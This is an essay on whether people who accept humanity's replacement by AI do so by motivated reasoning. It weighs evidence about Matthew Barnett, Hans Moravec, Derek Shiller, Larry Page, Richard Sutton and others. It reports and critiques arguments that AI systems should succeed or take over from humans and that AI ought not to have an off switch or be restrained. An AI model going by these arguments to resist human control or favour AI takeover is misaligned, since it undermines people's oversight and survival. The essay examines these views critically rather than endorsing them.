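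The last 20 builders could still have changed their minds for different reasons. Some might be protecting their pay or pride, and others might have heard a good argument from a colleague. Studying people who leave their jobs can help separate these reasons, but those who resign may have done so because their opinions had already changed. It would be better to follow people who lose their jobs when a company closes a whole team. If their acceptance of replacement fades once they have sold their shares and found work in another field, their stake in AI was probably supporting it, though acceptance that lasts could still come from self-respect.

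Such a study would need about 4,700 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 13% and 15%, and researchers would struggle to find that many applicants who only just got in. Asking people to rate how bad replacement would be, instead of asking whether they accept it, would reveal smaller shifts with fewer people.

Another difficulty is that employees may not answer candidly. A list experiment would protect people with an unpopular view by concealing each person's answer, but researchers could then estimate only how the share of people holding that view changed in each group, not who had changed their mind. To follow individuals, they would have to rely on employees to be frank about human extinction in a survey that tracks them for years.

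### What people know about their own reasons

Asking people whether they are biased can sometimes reveal a bias. Cusimano and Lombrozo (2023), in *People recognize and condone their own morally motivated reasoning*, found that people will admit to a bias if they think it does them credit, although psychologists have long assumed that people don't notice their biases.

In one experiment, 1,070 Americans each read about one of two real studies of tipping in Houston restaurants. The studies used very similar methods, but one found that ethnic minorities tipped less than white customers and the other found no difference. People who knew only the methods and aims of the study that found a difference rated its quality at 3.84 out of 7, on average. Those who also knew its result rated it at 3.49. Learning the result of the other study did not change how people rated that study.

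This looks like the experiment that Tappin and colleagues criticised, with the same methods and a different conclusion, but Cusimano and Lombrozo had used a separate survey to check what people expected. On average, people guessed that Black customers did tip less, though they weren't at all sure. So their prior beliefs gave them no reason to be harder on the study that found this.

Participants then rated how much they had been influenced by the thought that it is disrespectful to judge people's tipping by their race. Those who had read the unwelcome result reported more influence (4.2 out of 7) than those who had read only about that study's methods and aims (3.6). So on average they had noticed what they were doing, and they weren't ashamed of it. Across the whole experiment, 74% of participants said this consideration had influenced them by the right amount.

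People were much less ready to cite personal advantage. In another study, Cusimano and Lombrozo had people divide 100 points among their reasons for a belief they held, such as that God exists or that pigs feel emotions as humans do. On average, people gave 59 points to evidence, 16 to moral benefits, and 12 in total to making life easier and being liked.

A builder might similarly say openly that they try not to be prejudiced against minds made of silicon, without mentioning their shares. That explanation could be true, even if incomplete. We could infer almost nothing from their silence about money, since people seldom give that kind of reason whether or not it affected them. But Cusimano and Lombrozo studied beliefs about facts and deliberately excluded moral beliefs, so applying their results to acceptance of replacement by AI is a guess.

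In some research, people admitted they had been biased in the past but denied that their current beliefs were biased. Yoshua Bengio's confession of motivated reasoning fits that pattern, because it concerns a view he had already given up. A builder who still accepts replacement by AI is much less likely to make such a confession, even if it would be true.

### Whether being good at reasoning helps

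*Bayesian or biased?*, by the researchers who criticised the standard experiments, tested whether people who reason well are less swayed by their wishes. It compared people's political beliefs after they received new information with what an unbiased person should have concluded. It measured analytic thinking with the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. More analytic people ended up closer to the unbiased answer, and there was little sign that they used their ability to defend their own side.

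That is encouraging for beliefs that researchers can check against a calculation. It is less clear that skill protects moral judgments, and the best-known evidence is discouraging. In 2012 the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman reported an experiment in which professional philosophers, other academics and members of the public judged a series of moral dilemmas in different orders. Some were versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless somebody sacrifices one. People tend to judge diverting the trolley with a switch more harshly if they have just considered pushing a man into its path. The order affected the philosophers, who probably knew such cases well, about as much as everyone else.

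Schwitzgebel and Cushman then asked about general principles, such as whether it is worse to harm someone as a means to an end than as a side effect. The philosophers' answers also depended on the order in which they had seen the dilemmas. At least some of them seem to have let that order shape their verdicts on the cases and then chosen principles to match, although many philosophers would say that they judge cases by their principles.

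The philosophers had nothing to gain from seeing one trolley problem before another, so their answers are evidence of rationalization without a motive and a reason for caution about order effects in general. Little and Nunnari acknowledge that an order effect needn't come from a wish, which is why they compared two similar experiments and looked for other signs that people were reading selectively.

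A successionist may defend AI replacement with a principle such as "what matters is whether a mind can feel, not what it is made of". The principle may be correct, and the successionist may sincerely believe it is why they accept replacement. But they could have accepted replacement first and adopted the principle afterward, and they could have accepted replacement because of something neither they nor their critics would think to mention.

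## Signs of rationalization, tested on people who accept AI replacement

We can't observe what someone would believe if they had no stake in the question, but we can often find out when they first argued for a view and how they answered their critics. Signs like these are evidence for or against rationalization, though none of them proves it.

How much a sign should change our minds depends on how much more common it is among people who are rationalizing than among people who aren't. In the invented example, 20 of the 150 builders who accept AI replacement (13%) do so because of the job. Suppose 12 of those 20 (60%) dodge the best objections to their view, and so do 39 of the other 130 (30%). If a builder dodges the objections, the chance that the job produced the belief rises from 13% to 12 in 51, or 24%. A second sign of the same strength would raise it to 38%, but only if the two signs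 were unrelated. Somebody who dodges objections probably won't say what would change their mind either, so we learn little more from finding both signs than from finding one. Nobody has measured how common these signs are among AI builders, so any judgment about a real person is rough.

### Whether the view is older than the stake

A person's stake in AI can't have created a belief they already held. Hans Moravec presented intelligent machines as humanity's descendants in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He co-founded Seegrid, which makes self-driving warehouse vehicles, in 2003, so he didn't invent the idea to defend that company.

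By 1988 Moravec had worked on robots for well over a decade, at Stanford and then at Carnegie Mellon University, which gave him a reason to hope they would turn out to be important. The dates don't rule out that motive, but they make guilt and despair less likely explanations, because he expected robots with human intelligence to become common within fifty years, which was distant enough to leave him little to dread.

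Matthew Barnett's record is easier to date. He co-founded Mechanize, a start-up that announced itself in April 2025 with the aim of automating all work. Before that announcement, he had argued on a forum for effective altruists that the interests of AI systems could matter as much as those of humans. On 30 December 2023, in *AI alignment shouldn't be conflated with AI moral achievement*, he distinguished getting AI to share human values from getting it to act morally. On 3 February 2024, in a thread called *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, he asked why effective altruists hadn't explored the case for speeding AI up. He argued that an asteroid could end civilization, whereas AI systems that replaced humans would continue it. Utilitarianism has no inherent preference for humans, and it generally favours large populations, which AI could provide. He developed the argument at length in *Analyzing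 the moral value of unaligned AIs* on 8 April 2024.

He had therefore published the core of his view more than a year before the company appeared, which is good evidence that Mechanize didn't produce the view. The view may well have influenced his decision to start the company, since someone who thinks faster AI is good has a reason to speed it up. But the timing doesn't show that he had no stake in early 2024. He was then working at Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, and founders usually think about a company for some time before they announce it.

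A person may also give different arguments for the same conclusion at different times. In early 2024, Barnett relied mainly on the moral worth of AI systems and the benefits to people alive today. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* quotes a later essay by Barnett and his two co-founders, which argues that the only real choice is whether to hasten the AI revolution or wait for others to start it. Barnett already had an AI company when he made this argument from inevitability, which would excuse almost any such company, though it may still be right.

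### Defenders with nothing obvious to gain

If people with no stake in AI also accept replacement, a stake can't be necessary for the belief. The philosopher Derek Shiller defended replacement in his 2017 *Bioethics* paper, *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*. He claims that we have a strong moral reason to give future generations a much better world if we can do so with comparatively little sacrifice. He assumes that we will be able to create artificial beings with whatever traits we choose, including the capacity for better lives than ours. He concludes that we should engineer our own extinction so that the planet's resources can go to them.

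That is a very explicit defence of AI replacement, and Shiller had no evident financial interest in it. The argument could persuade someone who found its premises plausible. An opponent could deny that extinction would harm us comparatively little, or argue that people can justifiably keep a world they already live in even if others would enjoy it more.

But academics have career incentives too. A philosopher who carefully defends a shocking conclusion is more likely to be published and discussed than one who argues that humanity should continue to exist. Philosophers also defend positions in print to see how far an argument goes, so a paper is weaker evidence of what its author believes than a remark to a friend.

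People outside the AI industry and universities may have other motives. The reader of Kulveit's post who would like at least AI to survive doesn't work in AI and so has no AI career to protect, but expects humans to destroy themselves and could be looking for something to hope for. To count as having no stake, someone would need to have no financial interest in AI and also not be in despair, which is hard to tell from a comment.

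Even if a defender of replacement were disinterested, that would tell us little about any particular builder's motives. Shiller's paper shows that somebody without AI shares was willing to argue for replacement. An engineer could cite the paper sincerely and still have accepted its conclusion because of their salary.

Critics of replacement can have a personal stake too. One began a long reply to Barnett's *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* by warning that he might be biased, because he worked on preventing AI takeover and had already put a lot of effort into it. If Barnett were right that a takeover might be morally neutral, years of the critic's work would matter much less than he had thought. A reader who discounts builders' opinions because of their jobs should discount safety researchers' opinions somewhat too.

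### Whether the view hurts the person who holds it

People rationalize to protect something or to feel better, so a belief that keeps making someone's life worse is harder to explain as a rationalization. Michael Druggan's posts before he left xAI are an example. Barnett's views hurt him less, but over a longer period. Many effective altruists fear an AI takeover, and Open Philanthropy, Epoch's main funder at the time, had close ties to effective altruism.

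A commenter on Barnett's thread suggested that a moral view may be worth reconsidering if it sounds like a film villain's monologue. Barnett acknowledged that people generally found his view repugnant but kept arguing for it, which suggests that he wasn't only seeking their approval.

A belief that hurts a person's reputation in one group may be popular in another, though. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* reports that Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist at Microsoft, said AI researchers regularly talk at dinners and parties about humans getting out of the way for AI. Lanier thinks few people really hold the belief, and he is hostile to it, so his impression may be exaggerated. But if he is even roughly right, a researcher whose view shocks the public can still be well liked by colleagues.

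A belief can also offer hope of a longer life, which is more valuable than popularity. Barnett wrote that developing AI and speeding up technology seemed the best chance of saving the current generation from ageing and death. That generation includes him and the people he loves. His wish to live longer is a good reason to want medical progress, and he states it openly. It would bias him only if it made him overestimate the chance of a cure or underestimate the danger of developing AI to get one. This motive is unrelated to Mechanize and predates the company, so the dates of his posts can't rule it out.

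Losing friends or a job over a belief can give someone a new reason to keep holding it, because if the belief is wrong, they lost them for nothing. Such losses are therefore better evidence about why a person first accepted a view than about why they still hold it ten years later.

### Whether acceptance depends on what the AI is like

Most reasons for accepting AI replacement would also rule out some replacements. If happiness is what matters, a universe full of machines that feel nothing would be a terrible loss. But a builder who accepts replacement because the idea is comforting needs to accept whatever the industry is likely to build.

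The entrepreneur Daniel Faggella says that AI development should aim to create a "worthy successor" to humanity, as Landymore reports. In his own writing, Faggella describes this as an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that people would gladly let it determine the future. He wants it to be conscious and able to keep developing new capacities, and he opposes an uncontrolled race to build it. A powerful but unconscious machine that killed everyone would be a failure by his standards. But he is firmly convinced that humans shouldn't be in charge forever, so his conditions only limit which machines should succeed us.

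Guillaume Verdon, the accelerationist, sets a much lower bar for a worthy successor. AI Frontiers quotes him as saying that we should follow the "will of the universe", and describes accelerationists who treat natural selection as a guide to what ought to happen. If whatever wins deserves to win, any AI that replaced us would be worthy. That would suit a builder who wants to approve of the result in advance. But such a permissive moral theory isn't necessarily self-serving, since someone who thinks the growth of intelligence is good in itself could hold it sincerely.

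Barnett's position lies between these two. He thinks it matters whether AI systems are conscious or have preferences, but he expects this to happen without much deliberate effort. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, he points out that humans and octopuses both seem to be conscious, although their last common ancestor was an extremely primitive flatworm. If consciousness evolved more than once, it may not be rare, and complex AI systems may well have it. He also expects systems that learn from human writing to pick up many human ideas about what is valuable.

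Wishful thinking can lead people to believe too easily that their condition for accepting replacement has been met. Even a demanding standard offers little protection if the person who sets it also decides, on thin evidence, that the next model meets it. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Kulveit gives a related warning that successionists often defend the modest claim that some form of succession might one day be desirable, then proceed as if they had shown that the forms likely to happen without intervention are good.

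A person's willingness to check whether their conditions for accepting replacement have been met may be more revealing than the conditions themselves. In the discussion of Barnett's thread, Ben Millwood argued that we should find out whether AI systems are worthy successors before handing them power. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, added that even someone who prefers the values of AI systems to human ones should probably try to improve those values rather than speed up development. Both points seem right, and they are awkward for anyone who sets conditions but opposes all delay. Barnett answers that waiting also has victims, because people die of old age every day while medicine catches up. That is a real reason to hurry, but it doesn't show that the condition has been met.

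Faggella's conditions count in his favour now, but Lilley and Wheaton's survey is a reason to be cautious about conditional promises. The best test would be a company building a powerful AI that clearly failed to meet his conditions.

### Rival builders and one's own children

Someone who says it doesn't matter who inherits the future, as long as the heirs are intelligent, should be about as content with a successor built by a rival company or an unfriendly country as with one built by their own. They should also accept the principle when their own family is at risk. If they drop it whenever it becomes inconvenient, it probably wasn't why they accepted replacement.

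Richard Sutton gave a talk on succession to AI for the 2023 World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. He doesn't seem to think that only North American AI should succeed humans, though speaking to a conference is weak evidence of that. He argues against controlling AI by comparing it to raising a child. According to Slashdot, he asked whether parents would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. He sees nothing sacred about human DNA and observed that most species eventually go extinct.

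The comparison works less well when the danger is extinction, because parents who would never want an off switch for their son would still restrain him if he attacked his sister. Sutton was also talking about species, and it is much easier to accept the loss of a species calmly than the loss of a particular child. It would be more revealing to ask him whether it would be OK for AI to kill his own relatives next year if that made the universe more interesting. Without his answer to a question like that, we can't say whether he applies his principle consistently.

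Some people apply impartial principles to their own children. AI Frontiers describes the philanthropist Zell Kravinsky, who said he would not let many children die so that his own could live. A successionist who said the equivalent about AI would pass the test, though most people would find the statement chilling. A successionist who couldn't say it might still believe in impartiality, since most people who believe in it also fail to live up to it.

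According to Slashdot, Lanier wrote in the New Yorker about hearing at AI conferences that people who have children become excessively committed to the human species. This turns the accusation of motivated reasoning against parents, as the people with a stake. The accusation has the same weakness whichever side it targets. Having a child might bias someone towards humans, or it might teach them something about the value of human life that a childless engineer has missed.

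The best-known case involving rivals is Larry Page's argument with Elon Musk. *Life 3.0*, a 2017 book by the physicist Max Tegmark, reports Page's remark that digital life is the natural and desirable next step. Page also argued that restraining digital minds would be wrong and that people should let the best minds win. Landymore places the conversation at Musk's birthday party in 2015, while Slashdot dates it to 2017, the year the book came out.

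Musk gave a blunter version in court in April 2026. He testified that Page had called him a "speciesist", meaning someone who unfairly favours his own species (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). According to Aaj TV's *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*, Musk also said that he had asked what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page had replied this would be fine as long as artificial intelligence survived.

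Tegmark's account supports the claim that Page welcomed digital life, but the remark about extinction comes from Musk alone. Musk was suing OpenAI and telling the jury that the organization existed because of Page's insult, so it suited his story to make Page seem callous. The remark could be accurate, but it is a poor basis for conclusions about Page's motives, especially more than ten years later.

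Musk added that Page refused to speak to him again after Musk recruited the researcher Ilya Sutskever to OpenAI. If Page only wanted the best minds to win, he should have minded less that a talented researcher was going to build them elsewhere. Perhaps he cared about Google's success more than was consistent with his principle. But anyone might be angry with a friend who hired away a valued colleague, and a person can welcome digital life while wanting his own company to create it. Even if Musk's testimony is entirely true, it makes it only slightly more likely that Page was rationalizing.

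### How Barnett answers objections

Someone whose conviction rests on reasons, unlike a rationalizer, should be able to say which premise matters most and what would change their mind. Barnett's forum threads contain an unusually long record of him doing this.

Barnett named several things that would change his mind. In February 2024 he wrote that he would be open to treating humans as especially valuable if he thought that wealth and technology would greatly improve their values, and that humans were more likely than AI systems to reflect on morality in the right way. In April he said he probably wouldn't accept a 40-point rise in the chance of human extinction in return for a cure for ageing. These are fairly specific commitments, though he could keep the last one and still accept a large rise in the risk of extinction.

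He also reported results that weaken his case. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* discusses a model by the economist Chad Jones of how much extinction risk people should accept in exchange for the benefits of AI. If each doubling of income improves life by the same amount, the wealth that AI might bring can justify a one-in-three chance of extinction. If the benefit of extra wealth levels off at a ceiling, even infinite wealth justifies only small risks. Large risks can become acceptable again if AI also lengthens lives, because it would then save lives as well as make people richer. Someone who only wanted a reason to develop AI faster could have quoted the first result and left out the second.

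Greenblatt raised a strong objection to the utilitarian case for speed. He estimated that developing AI a year earlier would increase civilization's total future resources by about one part in ten billion. If the distant future is what matters, almost any lasting improvement in how AI turns out would be worth more. Barnett replied that nobody had shown that safety research would produce lasting improvements. He thought AI systems' values might drift anyway, so he preferred to compare the two strategies by their near-term effects.

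That is a reasonable reply, but it changes the argument. The February post had suggested that total utilitarianism might straightforwardly recommend faster AI because it would allow enormous populations. If we can't predict effects that far ahead, those populations can't support speeding up either. Barnett conceded that the long-term effects of both strategies were very speculative. That leaves mostly the benefit to people alive today, which is a good reason but smaller in scale.

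A later exchange is harder to judge. Barnett had asked his Twitter followers which societies they would let immigrate from another universe. Most who had voted by then were happier to admit ordinary humans than people who looked human but cared only about making paperclips. Barnett thought that only partiality towards humanity could explain this. Greenblatt replied that he would be about as happy with very strange aliens who had something like morality as with ordinary humans, and quite unhappy with humans who wanted only paperclips. He preferred creatures that think about morality, whatever their species.

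Greenblatt's point about aliens seems to answer the charge of species bias. Barnett replied that it was also partiality to assume, without good arguments, that humans or other evolved beings would be more thoughtful than AI systems. But whether they would be is a factual question, and calling the assumption partiality makes a possible mistake sound like a prejudice. Soon afterwards Barnett said that they were talking past each other, took a break from replying and offered to continue on a call. A critic could see this as evasion, but he could also have been tired of arguing online.

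On balance, this record counts against rationalization, because Barnett sought out informed opponents and admitted exaggerating at least once. But people can argue well for a belief that they hold for other reasons, and what they want to be true can affect which side they think has the burden of proof. Barnett tends to ask his opponents to show that human control would be better, while they ask him to show that AI control would be as good. Silence is also weaker evidence of rationalization than it seems, because a shy person who never replies to critics may have excellent reasons for a belief.

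### What shared networks can establish

A September 2026 essay in AI Frontiers argues that people who influence AI development sincerely hold utilitarian beliefs that could lead to humanity's replacement. A forum post, *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s*, attributes the essay to Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety. Besides mentioning the marriages and the shared house, the essay says that effective altruists have preferentially hired fellow utilitarians and have held the main alignment leadership positions at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

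The shared house is some evidence about timing. Dario Amodei and Holden Karnofsky lived there together in 2016, about five years before Amodei co-founded Anthropic. If both men were already utilitarians then, their shares in the company can't be the reason. But living together shows only that they knew each other, not that they agreed about the fate of humanity. According to the essay itself, the people it names may not endorse human extinction at all.

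Close networks could even support the opposite conclusion. Someone whose spouse, friends and employer share a moral outlook would find it hard to abandon, which gives them a stake in keeping it. Hiring like-minded people would also produce a company full of utilitarians through selection alone. Because the same facts fit sincere reasoning, social pressure and selection, we can't use them to tell these explanations apart. Even proof that someone is sincere wouldn't rule out rationalization.

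Published arguments are better evidence. An AI Frontiers essay cites the philosopher Matthew Adelstein, who proposes handing control to "philosophically reflective AIs" because, he argues, they would be more likely than humans to answer important moral questions correctly. Readers can check that argument, which includes a condition the AI systems would have to meet. The essay also quotes Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, who wrote that "human takeover might be worse than AI takeover", and explains that he was comparing AI with one person ruling the world. Without that context, the quote would sound like a preference for machines over human democracy.

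One commenter on *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's* objected that the essay makes effective altruists seem happy for humans to go extinct, when they are almost obsessively worried about extinction. A utilitarian might want humans to stay in control because AI systems may be incapable of wellbeing, or may suffer. Another commenter pointed out that a successionist who wants a flourishing AI still has to solve the problem of giving it the right goals. These replies show that a utilitarian can have good reasons to oppose AI replacement, though they don't show that the essay is wrong about everyone.

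### Getting the view right before explaining it

Looking for the motive behind a belief makes sense only if the person holds that belief. One forum critic worried that Barnett's posts could imply that human extinction might be fine if it led to more happiness overall. Barnett replied, "I do not regard the extinction of humanity as anything close to 'fine.'" He called the death of every human "a devastating tragedy" and said he didn't want an AI to replace him, or anyone else, by force.

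*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* also calls extinction a tragedy, mainly because everyone alive would die, so Barnett was not simply retreating under pressure. But the paper says this would not be far worse than billions of people dying of old age over several decades, as will happen without a cure for ageing. Many readers will find that comparison shocking, so the critic had some reason to be alarmed. Barnett claims that extinction would be terrible for humans but would not end everything of value, because a civilization of AI systems could continue.

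An accurate critic would therefore ask why he accepts some extra risk of extinction for medical progress, and why he doubts that human control is much better than AI control. Self-interest could still influence both opinions, but they are less strange than being content for everyone to die, so they need less psychological explanation. Critics who start with the stranger belief make rationalization look more likely than it is.

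| Sign | What it indicates | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The view is older than the stake | The stake didn't create the view | An earlier stake, such as pride in a career, may have done so |
| The person has no evident stake | People can reach the view without that motive | Despair and academic ambition are stakes too, and are harder to see |
| The view costs the person something | They probably didn't adopt it for comfort or approval | Another group may reward it, and the cost can become a reason to keep believing |
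| Acceptance depends on what the AI is like | A moral reason is guiding the judgment | The person may decide too easily that the AI qualifies |
| The principle holds for rivals and family | The principle is a real reason for the view | Sincere people often fail to live up to their principles |
| The person answers objections and says what would change their mind | Counterarguments could still change the view | Skilled debaters can do this for a belief they hold for other reasons |

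## Whether a self-serving origin counts against the view

Even if researchers proved that an engineer accepts replacement by AI because the belief lets her feel proud of her job, she might still be right. Rejecting a claim just because of where it came from is known as the genetic fallacy. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of benzene's ring structure while dreaming of a snake biting its own tail. Dreams are a poor guide to chemistry, but independent experiments have shown that benzene is a ring.

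In an essay of the 1940s, C. S. Lewis named a common form of the mistake "Bulverism." He imagined a boy called Ezekiel Bulver, who hears his father insist that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. His mother answers, "Oh, you say that because you are a man." In the passage quoted in A Pilgrim in Narnia's *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up* (2017), Bulver realizes that he never needs to refute anyone, because he can assume that his opponent is wrong and explain the error. Saying "You only accept AI replacement because you own the shares" is Bulverism unless the speaker has already shown what is wrong with accepting replacement.

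Lewis's own comparison was with a man who has done his accounts and believes he has plenty of money in the bank. In the part of the essay that Futility Closet (2023) reprints, Lewis says that anyone who suspects wishful thinking has to work through the sum. If the sum is wrong, it then makes sense to ask why he got it wrong.

That advice works for bank balances but is harder to follow for AI replacement. Nobody can yet check whether AI successors would be conscious, and people disagree about how much it would matter if they were. When we can't check a claim ourselves, we have to rely partly on other people's judgment, so it matters what might have swayed them.

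### What a reader can check

Anyone who understands an argument can examine it, whatever its author's motives. Derek Shiller, in arguing for artificial successors, assumes that we could give them better lives than ours with comparatively little sacrifice. That assumption would be just as plausible if he owned a stake in an AI company.

A speaker's motives do matter when she offers testimony. Suppose a builder who owns shares in an AI company says, "I've worked with these systems for ten years, and I'm confident their successors will be kind." Listeners can't inspect her ten years of impressions, so they have to decide how far to trust her, and her shares are relevant to that decision. Intuitions are a bit like testimony from oneself. If it just seems to her that a galaxy of happy machines would be as good as a galaxy of happy people, how much weight that impression deserves depends on whether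 such things tend to seem true to her because they are true.

Most arguments about AI replacement contain an intuition, often in the premise the conclusion most depends on. Philosophers disagree about how much this matters. Herman Cappelen and Max Deutsch have argued that experiments on people's intuitions are irrelevant to how philosophers work. Egler (2019), in *No hope for the Irrelevance Claim*, replies that this could be right only if intuitions played no significant role in philosophy, which he doesn't think they can establish. If Egler is right, a successionist can't dismiss every question about bias by pointing to a valid argument. But readers can still consult their own intuitions instead of the author's, and if the premise seems true to a reader with nothing to gain, the author's stake no longer matters much.

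An author with a stake in the conclusion can also mislead people using only good arguments. Suppose there are five serious arguments for accepting replacement by AI and five against, and a company's essay presents only the five in favour. A reader who checks each one will find no mistake and still end up too confident. The choice of arguments is a kind of testimony, because the reader trusts the author not to have left out anything important.

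### The debunking argument in three steps

Someone who wants to do more than sneer at builders can offer a debunking argument, which tries to show that a belief is unjustified because its causes have nothing to do with its truth. For a builder who accepts AI replacement, it would go like this:

1. A motive, such as the wish to feel good about their work, produced the belief.
2. That motive would have produced the belief whether or not it was true.
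3. So the belief lacks support.

The first premise is a psychological claim, and the experiments and surveys give it only limited support. Even where it is true, a person may still hold a belief for different reasons than the ones that first led them to it. An engineer could have accepted replacement at 25 to impress her colleagues, then spent ten years studying the arguments and found them convincing.

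Some explanations of a belief also justify it. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, gives the example of believing that his friend Tom's new baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby is called Owen. The memory justifies the belief, since most Owens are boys. If someone holds a belief about AI because they needed to sleep at night, that motive explains the belief but doesn't justify it.

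The second premise is more plausible when the motive is comfort or money. A frightened person needs comfort just as much whether the machines will be happy or feel nothing, and an engineer's shares are worth the same either way. But a motive can also lead someone to good evidence. A builder who badly wants to create worthy successors might spend years learning about consciousness and end up better informed than a critic who finds the subject distasteful. What the builder learned may still be true, even though the inquiry began with a wish.

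Even if both premises are true, the conclusion follows only for someone who has no other support for the belief. An engineer who learns that she accepted replacement by AI out of vanity should judge the view again by her remaining arguments. She might end up in doubt or with a weaker version of the same view. The argument gives her no reason to adopt the opposite view, that AI replacement would be bad.

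### When an influence should worry someone

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate study in 1961. He later noticed that Oxford students of his generation tended to accept a distinction between statements that are true by meaning alone, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", and statements whose truth depends on how the world is. Harvard students tended to reject it. Both groups knew the same arguments, and Cohen found it disturbing that he might hold his view because of where he went to university.

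Ronald Dworkin thought that a person whose upbringing shaped their belief could count themselves lucky that it led them to the truth. Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, thinks this can't be right in general. If she learned that a hypnotist had made her believe that Portland is the capital of Maine, she ought to doubt that belief, even though the hypnotism has no bearing on which city is the capital.

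Her main example is an imaginary experiment. You read some data about whether pets help chronically ill old people, find it compelling and buy your grandmother a puppy. Then the experimenters write to say that they had used hidden images to push half the participants towards this conclusion, and everyone they pushed had accepted it. They won't tell you which half you were in. You can't reassure yourself by saying that pets obviously do help and how lucky you were to see it, because you would say the same if the images had worked. Vavova puts the chance that they influenced you at 50%. (It would be higher if some of the others had remained unconvinced. If only half of them had accepted the conclusion, two out of every three believers would have seen the images.)

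The experimenter who read the same data doesn't have this problem. Someone might have influenced her too, but she has no particular reason to think so. Vavova proposes that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken about it. A reason is independent if it doesn't rely on the belief in question or on the arguments that led to it.

An engineer who accepts AI replacement could set that view aside and ask whether people in her position tend to get such questions wrong. Suppose that equally able people who went into medicine know the same arguments and mostly reject replacement. She may have good reason to think that working on AI has taught her more than they know about what AI systems can do. It's much less obvious that her work has taught her more about whether the end of humanity would matter, so her disagreement with the doctors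 on that question should worry her.

How much this should worry her depends on how likely it is that the job produced her belief. In the invented example with 150 builders, the job produced the belief in 20 of them, or 13%. Suppose she is 80% sure that replacement would be fine, would be 40% sure without the job's influence, and learned nothing relevant from the job. If all she knows is that she is one of the 150, she should give the 80% figure a weight of 87% and the 40% figure a weight of 13%, which comes to about 75%. If someone proved that the job was responsible, she should drop to 40%. A general suspicion about builders therefore justifies a small correction, much smaller than proof about one person would.

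White is more sceptical that origins matter. As Vavova reports his view, any real force in Cohen's worry comes from disagreement. Intelligent people at Harvard thought otherwise, which would be disturbing however Cohen had formed his opinion. Vavova answers that a bad influence can affect everyone, leaving no one to disagree. If the citizens of a country discovered that a dictator had brainwashed them all, they would have excellent reason to doubt their beliefs, even though they all agreed. Similarly, if nobody at a company objected to AI replacement because everyone had the same incentives, the engineer couldn't take much comfort from her colleagues' agreement.

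Some philosophers think that the same evidence can support more than one reasonable conclusion, and that seems plausible for a question as strange as AI replacement. One careful person may put more weight on loyalty to humanity, and another on the happiness of whoever exists. If both are reasonable, learning that a different career would have given you the other view is less alarming. But Vavova points out that some worry remains, because a person can also fail by their own standards. An engineer who prides herself on weighing everyone's interests equally should be troubled to find that she ignores the interests of people who don't want AI to replace them.

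Many cases will fall in between, with too little evidence to justify giving up a belief but too much to ignore. Yarandi, in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, calls these "gray cases" and argues that they give the person a reason to address the worry. A builder might ask a well-informed opponent to go through the argument line by line, or find out whether it persuades a friend with no shares. This seems the right response for most builders who accept replacement, since hardly any of them could know that a motive was responsible for their view.

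### A principle that would undermine nearly everything

White and Vavova both think it would be too strict to require people to give up a belief unless they can show, without relying on it, that they are good judges of the subject. White objects that this requirement resembles a traditional argument for scepticism. Nobody can show that their senses work, or that they aren't dreaming, without already assuming it. The requirement would also count against beliefs that hardly anyone wants to abandon, such as the belief that slavery is wrong. Most people who hold that belief would probably have thought otherwise if they had grown up among slave owners, and many couldn't defend it without assuming that people matter equally.

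Vavova's weaker principle avoids this because it requires positive evidence of a mistake, not just the possibility of bias. She also describes a belief so basic that everything else a person thinks rests on it. Setting it aside would leave that person with nothing to judge it by, so her principle doesn't require them to give it up. For some people, the conviction that humanity should continue may be nearly that basic. A successionist would be wrong to treat their inability to defend it independently as a refutation.

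Successionists sometimes say that attachment to the human species is only an evolved instinct. Evolution presumably did favour creatures that cared about their own offspring, whether or not those offspring were objectively valuable. But it also gave us pleasure and pain, and so presumably shaped our sense that happiness is good and suffering bad. Someone who dismisses attachment to our species because of its origin will have trouble keeping the belief that happiness is good, and the case for filling the universe with happy machines depends on that belief. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer have tried to resist this by arguing that evolution can't explain impartial concern for everyone's good, since caring equally about strangers wouldn't have helped anybody's genes. If their argument works, it supports impartiality more than it supports the belief that happiness is good.

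### The argument over Kulveit's post

In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Jan Kulveit explains why successionism spreads and deliberately leaves aside whether it is true. In the comments, the AI researcher Richard Ngo called it bad form to psychologize political opponents before answering their arguments. He would have preferred three separate posts, or at least three parts in this order: a neutral account of how ideologies spread, a reply to successionism, and only then a theory of why people believe it. Lewis recommended a similar order.

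Ngo also thought someone could write much the same post about AI safety. He compared Kulveit's approach to teaching people about cognitive bias by using Republicans as the standard example, which would annoy half the audience and teach the other half that bias is something their opponents have. He admitted to making a similar mistake in a post that introduced a general idea by using it to explain "wokeness".

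Kulveit accepted part of this. He had some of the same concerns about how belief in doom spreads, had made notes on it, and agreed that he could have used several ideologies as examples. But he had found that readers don't see the point of the general theory without an example. He added that explaining how almost any ideology spreads tends to weaken it. That remark supports Ngo more than Kulveit, because if such explanations weaken true beliefs as readily as false ones, a reader who feels less drawn to successionism after reading the post hasn't learned that it is false.

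The post isn't pure Bulverism, since an appendix gives several short arguments against successionism, and one reader pointed out that others had already written a great deal on the subject. Another reader defended the post by arguing that people who openly want to replace the human race are dangerous, so it is useful to know how someone becomes one of them. That is a fair reason for opponents of successionism to study its psychology, but it doesn't give an undecided person a reason to oppose successionism.

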